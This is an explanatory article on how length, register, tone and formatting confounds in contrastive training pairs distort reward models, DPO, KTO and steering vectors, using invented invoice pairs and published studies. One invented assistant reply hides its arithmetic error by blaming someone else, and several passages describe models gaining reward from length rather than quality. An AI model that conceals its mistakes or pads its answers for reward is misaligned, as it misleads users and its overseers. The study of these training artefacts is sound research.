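# Length, register and tone confounds in contrastive training pairs

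## What a contrastive pair teaches, and how a confound gets in

Developers of AI language models often teach a trait by comparison. Honesty, for example, is hard to define in a rule, but it is fairly easy to write two texts for the same or a similar input, one that shows the trait and one that lacks it. These two texts form a contrastive pair. Developers train models on sets of these pairs, and researchers use them to find where a trait shows up in a model's internal activity. Both uses assume that the trait is the difference between the two texts.

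The two examples in a contrastive pair often differ in more than the intended axis, the one trait the pair is meant to vary. A confound is another difference that regularly accompanies the intended one, so that either could explain what the model learned. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image editing, where a direction for "age" computed from examples that are mostly old men captures gender as well as age. In text, the usual confounds are length, formality, warmth and layout.

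Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit its mistakes and writes 200 contrastive pairs to train it. (This set and all the figures given for it below are invented.) In every pair, a user points out an error, and one reply admits it while the other hides it. In one pair, the user had asked for the total of some invoices and now writes, "The invoices come to £1,480, but you told me £1,840. What happened?"

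The honest reply reads: "I apologise for the discrepancy. The total that I provided was incorrect because I transposed two digits when I copied the sum, and I did not verify the figure before I reported it. The correct total is £1,480. I would recommend that you also review the monthly average in my previous message, since I calculated it from the erroneous total and it is therefore overstated."

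The concealing reply reads: "Yep, £1,480 is right! Looks like someone changed one of the invoices after I added them up."

The replies differ in honesty, as the developer wanted, but also in length. The honest one has 64 words and the other has 17, a gap of roughly 50 to 60 tokens (the words or parts of words that models read and write). The honest reply is also more formal, like a letter from an accounts department, while the other reads like a text message. These differences can arise even when the developer is careful, because an admission has to say what went wrong and what else it affects, while a cover-up can be brief. The other 199 pairs may well follow the same pattern.

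### Length, register, tone and format

Length is easy to define because we can count tokens. Format is visible layout, such as headings, lists, bold type and multiple-choice options. Register and tone are harder to define.

Register is the level and kind of language. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, follow the linguists Biber and Conrad in tying it to the situation of use: the purpose, the audience, whether the language is spoken or written, and the circumstances of production. A research article and a conversation between friends differ in register even when they report the same fact. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, separate register from style, which in linguistics means the language habits of a person or group, and place formality nearer to register. *LLMs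 Contain Multitudes* (2026) lists the marks of formal English: words with Latin roots, nouns that end in -tion or -ment, hedges such as "perhaps", and connectives such as "therefore". The honest reply about the invoices contains "discrepancy", "erroneous" and "therefore". The same paper found that models tend toward formal language even in neutral contexts, so a set in which a model drafts one side and a person writes the other can pick up an unplanned register gap.

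Tone is the attitude a text conveys, such as warm, blunt, confident or flattering. Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers, sorts tone into five steps from very negative to very positive. It instructs its classifier to ignore whether the content itself is cheerful or grim, and it treats tone as a separate variable from length and formatting in its statistics. Tone can change while register stays the same. A formal letter, for example, can be gracious or icy. In the invoice pair both change, because the honest reply is formal and apologetic while the concealing reply is casual and breezy.

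Not everybody draws the lines in the same places. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, who measure 40 traits in pairs of model responses, file verbosity under format and formal language under tone. The filing matters little so long as each feature gets its own measurement, because the features travel together. In votes from Arena's leaderboard Findeis and colleagues found that conciseness opposes structured formatting, and that factual correctness tends to go with verbosity, structure and confidence. (An AI annotator made those judgements, and they warn that its own biases may exaggerate the links.)

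It is also hard to change one feature deliberately without changing another. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote short answers about the health benefits of exercise to magnify one feature in each. One rewrite was a numbered list, another used jargon such as "hemodynamic homeostasis", and a third praised the user's "insightful question". The rewrite that was only meant to be longer also had a more formal register, with "strengthens muscles" becoming "muscular fortification through resistance training".

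Models also respond strongly to these features. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared how well researchers can push two models toward a range of stylistic traits, and bullet points, formal tone and informal tone ranked in the top ten for both. An accidental difference in one of these features is therefore likely to affect what a model learns from the pair.

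### Three formulas and no place for the intention

One use of pairs is to build a reward model, which scores responses. Developers fit it to the pairs, and its scores then guide the further training of a chatbot. The side of a pair that training favours is the chosen response, and the side it disfavours is the rejected response. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out for a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with $r$ for the score:

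$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

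The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and it is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the topic and difficulty of the question cancel out, which is the main appeal of pairs. But any difference between the two responses can still affect the loss, and the formula has no term for why one was preferred.

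Two reward models could score the invoice set in different ways. One gives a reply 3 points for admitting a mistake and nothing for anything else. The other gives 1 point for every 20 tokens, regardless of honesty. If the honest reply is 60 tokens longer in every pair, both models score it 3 points higher and give it a 95% chance of being the better reply. Both have a loss of about 0.049, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them. But when the admission is 20 tokens long and the excuse is 80, the first model gives the admission a 95% chance of being better, while the second gives the excuse that same chance.

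*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same problem in causal terms. Attributes such as factuality and relevance determine how good an answer is. Length and formatting are spurious attributes, which correlate with people's preferences in the data but don't determine quality, and the correlation may change in another data set. A reward model fitted to one data set can't distinguish the two groups from the loss alone.

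Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs directly. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally a copy from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. Each term of the form $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ does the job of a score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. The rest is the Bradley-Terry loss again.

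Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The update therefore affects the whole reply. In the invoice pair, it affects "erroneous" and "therefore" as well as the words that admit the mistake.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight on each pair's update is $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. Both rewards start at zero, so the weight starts at 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 once the chosen response leads by 3 points, whatever produced the lead. If a model can build that lead from length and register, the pairs soon do little to push it toward honesty. The reward model's loss has the same property. Which feature a model learns first depends on the model and the data, and can't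 be determined from the formula alone.

The third use involves no training. When a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, record the activations for both sides of each pair, subtract one from the other, and average over the $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

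Here $h_i^{+}$ are the activations on the side with the trait and $h_i^{-}$ are those on the side without it. The result is a steering vector. Researchers scale or reverse it and add it to the activations while the model writes, to strengthen or weaken the trait. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still builds its own vectors this way. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to tell the two sides of a pair apart, learns from the same mixture of differences.

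Subtraction removes what the two sides have in common. Panickssery and colleagues argue that if only the answer varies within a pair and the rest of the prompt stays constant, the confounding variables cancel. That is reasonable to expect for their own pairs, because both sides contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. It is less reasonable for two freely written replies, which have little in common besides the prompt.

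Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to the activations of the negative sides, brings them closest to those of the positive sides, measured by average squared error. It is optimal for whatever pairs are used, but Im and Li stress that its quality depends on the data. In the invoice set, the honest replies are also about 60 tokens longer than the concealing ones, so adding the optimal vector shifts activations toward both honesty and length.

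### Which differences cancel

The two sides of a pair can differ in many ways without harm, as long as the differences don't mostly run in the same direction across the set. In a multiple-choice set, for example, the answer letter differs in every pair. But if the wanted answer is A about as often as it is B, the letter adds to the average in about half the pairs and subtracts from it in the other half.

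In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) checked for this in models that answer questions about images, where the wanted trait was noticing that a question is ambiguous. In the layers they steered, the vector from multiple-choice pairs separated wanted from unwanted answers with at least 99.2% accuracy but separated A from B no better than chance. They also built vectors from freely written responses, and warned that those may capture differences in length and wording. The multiple-choice vectors worked more consistently, but their drawback is a format gap, since they come from exam-style letters and have to work on open-ended prose.

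When a single word can express a trait, the contrast can be even cleaner. The text pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) are sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Admitting a mistake takes more than one word, so the invoice set needs full replies, which risk also differing in length, register or tone.

Suppose the honest reply in the invoice set were 60 tokens longer in 100 pairs and 60 tokens shorter in the other 100. The average gap would be zero, and length would not contribute to the steering vector. If a coin toss decided which reply was longer in each pair, 200 pairs would typically leave an average gap of about 4 tokens ($60/\sqrt{200}$), and a larger set would leave less. Panickssery and colleagues are right that hundreds of varied pairs reduce this kind of noise. But if the 60-token gap is in the same direction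 in every pair, the average stays at 60 tokens no matter how many pairs the set contains.

A confound does not have to appear in every pair to affect what a reward model learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. Where only one of the two responses used list-style structure, people had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. A reward model that gives higher scores to structured responses will do better on such data than one that ignores structure.

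Reward models and DPO can also learn patterns that an overall average hides, because both take the prompt into account. If long replies win on coding questions and short ones win in small talk, the average length gap may be zero, but a model can still learn to be long-winded about code. This is one reason to ask for token-length parity, meaning about the same number of tokens on both sides, within each pair as well as on average. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes a real collection about the size of the invented one, with 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, matched within each pair for length, topic and sentence structure.

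### A worked example with two directions

The effect of a steady gap depends on its size relative to the signal from the trait itself. Suppose, still with invented figures, that honesty and length correspond to perpendicular directions in a model's activations. Admitting a mistake moves the activations 2 units along the honesty direction, and each extra token moves them 0.05 units along the length direction. The honest replies are on average 60 tokens longer, so length contributes $60 \times 0.05 = 3$ units, and the steering vector is 2 units of honesty plus 3 units of length.

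The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The steering vector has a total size of $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.61$, so

$$\cos(v, \text{honesty}) = \frac{2}{3.61} \approx 0.55, \qquad \cos(v, \text{length}) = \frac{3}{3.61} \approx 0.83$$

The developer would label this direction "honesty", but it is closer to length. Increasing it adds 1.5 units of length for every unit of honesty.

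If the gap shrinks to 10 tokens, length contributes only 0.5 units. The total size is then about 2.06, the cosine with honesty rises to about 0.97, and the cosine with length drops to 0.24. The two contributions are equal at 40 tokens. The leftover gap of 4 tokens from the coin tosses would barely change the vector's direction, leaving its cosine with honesty above 0.99. Under these assumptions, the replies in a pair set don't need to match exactly in length, but an extra sentence or two per reply is enough for length to contribute more than honesty.

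Real directions need not be perpendicular. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.53 between the mean-difference vectors for an empathetic and a formal style in a small Llama model. If honesty and length overlapped that much, the same 2 and 3 units would give a vector with a cosine of 0.82 with honesty and 0.92 with length. The cosine with honesty would rise from 0.55 to 0.82 even though the pairs and their 60-token gap had not changed. A high cosine with the intended direction is therefore weak evidence of a clean set when the directions overlap.

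Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran a real experiment much like this, with topic in place of length. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five groups by topic. For each concept they built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction. The steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data. When they subtracted the part of the skewed vector that lay along the topic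 direction, the score rose to 0.583.

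## One extra bold heading per pair

A difference of one bold heading per pair can badly degrade a model's writing. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs they selected only by their number of headings, then counted the headings it wrote.

Geng and colleagues took prompts from Tülu 3, an open collection of training data for chatbots, and added a request to include bold sections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the training answers under a stricter instruction that fixed the number of sections, and a script checked the count. This gave 16,384 training examples. They then trained the same model with DPO, which used pairs of answers, and separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used only the chosen answers. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per answer, so an answer with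 two or three had fewer than usual.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |

In the sample answer that Geng and colleagues print, the count of bold sections rises from 5 to 89 because the trained model bolded almost every word separately and the script counted each one. The reported 81.1 therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote 81 sections in the ordinary sense. They tried four learning rates and two values of $\beta$, and kept the combination that did best on a validation set. If "best" meant the most bold sections, as their definition of quality here suggests, then 81.1 is the highest of eight runs, and a typical run may have raised the count less.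 Reversing the pairs lowered the count to 1.1, so the direction of the effect is clear.

### Why DPO overshoots

Geng and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods with a much simpler model, a logistic regression that gives each input $x$ a label of 0 or 1. The student has parameters $\theta$, and its predicted probability of a 1 is $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$. If it imitates a chosen label $y_c$, each training step moves $\theta$ in the direction

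$$\big(y_c - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)\,x$$

The student's own prediction is part of this expression. As the prediction approaches the example, the step shrinks, so the example acts as a target. If the student instead learns to prefer $y_c$ over a rejected label $y_r$, the step is the difference between two such terms:

$$\big(y_c - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)\,x - \big(y_r - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

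The prediction now cancels out, so the step depends only on the difference between the two labels and stays the same however far the student has already moved.

DPO is less crude than this, because its updates shrink as the model favors the chosen response more strongly. But they never change sign, so they don't correct the model once it uses more than three headings. Suppose training doubles the odds of a three-heading answer against a two-heading one, and the model applies the same factor to every further heading. The odds of ten headings against two then rise by a factor of $2^8$, or 256, even though no training answer had ten.

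The pairs would also fit the lesson that three is the right number of headings, because none of them contains an answer with four. The model evidently didn't learn that, probably because it writes token by token, and the token that was reliably more common in the chosen answers was the marker for bold text. Raising the probability of that marker everywhere would mean any word could end up bold, which matches how the sample answer looks.

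SFT mostly behaved as the simple model predicts. Training on three-section answers lowered the average count from 5.9 to 4.4, and training on two-section answers lowered it to 2.9. But training on nine-section answers raised it to 24.6, so imitation can overshoot too. A few runaway answers could raise an average that much, but Geng and colleagues don't give the spread.

### What the equal-count pairs imply for parity

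In the run with three sections on both sides, every answer had about half as many sections as the model normally wrote, but the model's section count barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.1. For DPO, then, the two sides need to match each other, not the model's usual output. If length works the same way, training a model that writes long answers on pairs where both sides are short should not make its answers shorter. SFT has no second side to cancel out the style of the examples, so the model learns that style.

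In this control, the two responses in each pair had exactly the same number of sections. Geng and colleagues did not try a set in which the preferred response had the extra section in half the pairs and the rejected response had it in the other half, so the experiment doesn't show whether parity on average is enough. Even small imbalances may matter, since one extra heading is a small gap by the standards of real data, yet it had an effect when it favored the same side in every pair.

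The experiment can't show what happens when the pairs also differ in the wanted trait. The heading count was the only consistent difference, apart from any extra text that came with a third section, so the model had nothing else to learn. The results can't be used to predict how much a model would learn of each trait in a set like the invoice pairs, where honesty comes with extra length and a formal register.

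### Pairs that differ in quality and style at once

The headings were a toy test of a broader claim, which Geng and colleagues call the delta learning hypothesis. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that preference training on some natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ makes the model better than the chosen response $y_c$. In these pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it wouldn't help, but the model would learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between the two responses.

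That idea is attractive because it makes good pairs easy to produce. Geng and colleagues used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as chosen and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected, with no judge to compare them. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

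Length can't easily explain this gain, because the chosen answers were shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777 for the rejected ones. This may be because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the limit. Geng and colleagues found other differences within the pairs. In some, only the larger model was right, in some it gave more detail, and in some it explained its reasoning while the smaller model gave only an answer.

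A stronger model also does some unwelcome things more often. After the same training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for resisting a well-known family of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) fell from 87.7 to 62.3. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, scoring 49.0 against 77.7, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the pairs passed this weakness on. That is probably only part of the cause, since the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 68.7. Pairs of this kind can also spread sycophancy.

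Their theory has a place for such side effects. In the logistic regression, let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher with the ideal parameters. The first steps of training improve the student only if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the teachers' difference points the same way as the student's existing errors. With $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and a gap of 0.3 between the teachers, the useful part is 0.108, and an overlap $s$ above 0.135 cancels it. Geng and colleagues prove that $s$ is usually tiny when there are many dimensions and the teachers' errors are random. A steady difference in style is not random. If the student is already too wordy and the stronger teacher is wordier than the weaker one, the overlap could be large.

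Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, looked for steady differences like these. They start from a simple formula for how well a single surface feature, such as the use of headings, identifies the chosen response. If the chosen model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, and the two write independently, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

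$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 70% of one model's answers have headings and 30% of the other's do, guessing which model wrote an answer by checking for headings is right 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that.

In pairs from Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen response was the longer one 82% of the time, by a median of 510 characters. Pairs from two sizes of OLMo 2 had almost no length gap, but a length check can miss differences in formatting. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier only on formatting marks, such as bold text and hash signs, in answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected responses in one OLMo 2 set, where guessing would score 50%, and 100% for another pair of models.

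Training on pairs from just two models also worked badly in Curci and colleagues' tests. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the original data, which came from many models and a judge, but lost 0.14 on average from the two-model sets. Drawing the answers from nine models, still with no judge, helped three of the four models but closed only part of the gap. All this fits the view that the models learned surface features, but Curci and colleagues did not remove those features and retrain, so the causal link is unproven. The choice of models also matters, since Geng and colleagues had found that pairs from two small Qwen models did as well as the original data for a larger OLMo 2 model, 55.0 against 54.8.

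Surface features can have so much influence partly because the intended difference is often missing. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also pairs larger with smaller models. The larger models were right more often, but checking final answers for correctness distinguished the two responses in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. In the rest, the training signal had to come from something other than a correct final answer.

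Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, went further and reversed the intended difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics pairs with a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one, and also on the opposite. One model wrote both sides, so a difference in style between two generators can't have affected the results. The untrained model scored about 71.1%, and every combination of correct and incorrect solutions improved on it, with scores from 71.9% to 73.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. But better reasoning presumably goes with correct answers, so this doesn't easily explain why the model also improved on the reversed pairs. At the least, a higher score after training is poor evidence that the model learned the intended difference.

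### Varying the strength of the confound

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, set the strength of the unwanted correlation at 10% in one condition and 90% in the other. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO on mathematical reasoning, instruction-following under constraints, and questions about a supplied document.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. It needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each response as desirable or undesirable, and they turn an ordinary set of $n$ pairs into $2n$ separate examples by splitting each pair. The score of a response is the log-ratio from DPO, $r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. KTO compares it with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has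 drifted from its starting point overall, and training raises the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a desirable response} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for an undesirable one} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind counts. A model that simply makes everything more likely raises $z_0$ along with $r$ and gains nothing. But if the desirable responses are regularly longer, length still separates the two groups after the pairs have been split, so KTO is open to the same confound.

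KTO treats the exceptions differently from DPO, though. Suppose a model has come to rely on length, and the short response is the good one in a few cases. If the chosen response trails by 3 points in DPO, the update has a weight of 0.95 out of 1, so the exception counts almost fully. In KTO, a desirable response that sits 3 points below the reference point (after scaling by $\beta$) gets less than a fifth of the maximum weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues see both a benefit and a drawback in this, because KTO tends to ignore mislabelled examples but may also ignore hard ones that the model needs to learn from. If a confound holds in 90% of the data, the hard examples are the ones that could correct it. On the other hand, when they trained without SFT first, DPO made responses dramatically longer, while KTO kept their length about the same.

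No method did best throughout in Shuieh and colleagues' results. Performance often, but not always, got worse at the higher level of correlation. DPO and KTO could hold up relatively well in mathematical reasoning, while SFT performed better in complex tasks that depend heavily on context. These results count against the idea that DPO is always the riskier choice when a confound is present, which the dramatic overshoot with the headings might suggest. However, they measure task performance, and a model can keep solving problems correctly while its answers get longer or use more bold type.

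## Longer answers in human preference data

Geng and colleagues added the extra heading on purpose, but the two responses in ordinary preference data differ in length without anyone intending it, and people pick the longer one more often. Several groups noticed early on that chatbots write longer answers after preference training, and most dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length.

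### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of pairs. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with human votes. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, with the more upvoted answer treated as the better one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a model wrote under contrasting prompts, for example with a request for unhelpful output added to the prompt for the rejected reply. Always picking the longer response would match the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, so the bias toward longer responses is fairly mild.

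Reward models trained separately on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD preference data provided the scores for training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If the answers had improved in other ways, rewards should have risen among answers of similar length. These within-group gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers started close to the length limit, so there was less reward to gain by making them longer. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers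 from before and after training fell into the same groups. A second run, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, produced more overlap and a share of 15%, which is still low.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer scores 1 if it has exactly $L$ tokens, and less the further its length is from $L$. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a control, they took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred each method's answer to the starting model's answer, with the average length in brackets.

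| Data set | PPO with reward model | PPO with length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models, so training those models on thousands of comparisons gave them no clear advantage over counting tokens. In the control on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than what the formula produced but won less often, which suggests that the simulated annotators weren't rewarding length alone. Training on the formula must therefore have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty was responsible, since padding an answer with repetition would take the model far from its starting point, while adding description would not. Without the penalty, answers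 grew to more than 160 tokens on both sets and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

The reward models favoured length much more strongly than their training data did. The longer response had won only 55.7% of the WebGPT training pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models gave the two responses similar scores in most of them. When a reward model clearly preferred one response, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one. A small number of easy pairs probably had a disproportionate effect, because length is easier to learn than most of what makes an answer good.

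To limit length during reinforcement learning, Singhal and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, leaving out very long answers and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Answers were usually shorter than with ordinary PPO but still longer than the starting model's, and some runs failed to improve the reward at all.

### From a four-token gap to answers twice as long

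Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. These gaps are small relative to the standard deviations within each group, which were about 74 tokens in the dialogues and 14 in TL;DR. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$, which leaves the model freer to drift, led to longer answers.

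Most of this happened early in training. In the dialogue run, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time, while length and drift kept growing. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learned to write longer answers but failed to learn subtler features. That would fit with how DPO gives a pair less weight once the chosen response has a clear lead over the rejected one.

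Testing DPO's implicit reward only on the training data would have missed its correlation with length. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation for responses in the data set, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward for answers the trained model wrote itself. Those answers were often far longer than anything common in the data, so the training pairs had done little to determine their reward. The model's use of bold headings also went beyond what was common in the data.

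### Length in MultiPref

Length gaps can be much wider in newer data. MultiPref is a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, each with votes from four of 227 annotators, half of them crowd workers and half experts. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, dropped the ties and kept the remaining 30,847 votes separate. In 58.7% of these votes, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of the time (odds of about 2.7 to 1). Pairs with a threefold difference made up 21% of the votes, and the odds there were only slightly higher, at about 2.9 to 1. Annotators seem to favour a clearly longer answer, but not much more strongly when the gap is extreme.

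Ferrara and colleagues trained two models on these votes with DPO. The average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 310 to 378 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These increases probably understate the data's total effect on length, because both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the responses that most annotators preferred, and a 512-token cap cut off the longest answers.

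In the same data, annotators preferred a response with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) over one without it at almost exactly the same odds as they preferred a much longer response. Yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62% in the small model, which is within the noise, and hardly at all in the larger one. How strongly annotators prefer a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much DPO will amplify it. DPO may have amplified formatting less than length because only 26% of the votes compared a formatted response with an unformatted one. Another possible reason is that length affects the DPO loss directly, as well as through the votes.

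### How a sum over tokens brings in length

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trace part of the problem to the formula for the implicit reward. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the implicit reward of a response with $T$ tokens is a sum:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^t \mid x)}$$

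where $y^t$ is the token at position $t$, whose probability also depends on the tokens before it. A longer response has more terms in its sum.

Suppose the honest reply in an invoice pair has 80 tokens and the concealing one has 20. (These figures are invented, like the rest of that set.) Partway through training, every token in both replies has a log-ratio of 0.1, meaning that it is about 10% more likely than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the honest reply has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times 80 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ and the concealing reply has $0.1 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Because the log-ratio per token is the same in both replies, the difference of 0.6 comes entirely from length. If the lengths were swapped, the honest reply's reward would be 0.6 lower than the concealing reply's.

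Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a longer chosen response get an inflated reward and therefore contribute more to training, which makes the model verbose. They are right about the reward, but the effect on training is less certain, because a larger reward lead for the chosen response also lowers the pair's weight. In the example, the pair with the long honest reply has a weight of 0.35 and the pair with the short one has a weight of 0.65. If training had lowered the probability of every token instead of raising it, the two weights would swap. The number of tokens whose probability an update raises or lowers, however, always grows with length. If long and short responses were chosen equally often, these changes would largely cancel at the start of training. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, it depends on length even with perfectly fair labels, but whether answers get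 longer depends on the labels and on how the model has drifted.

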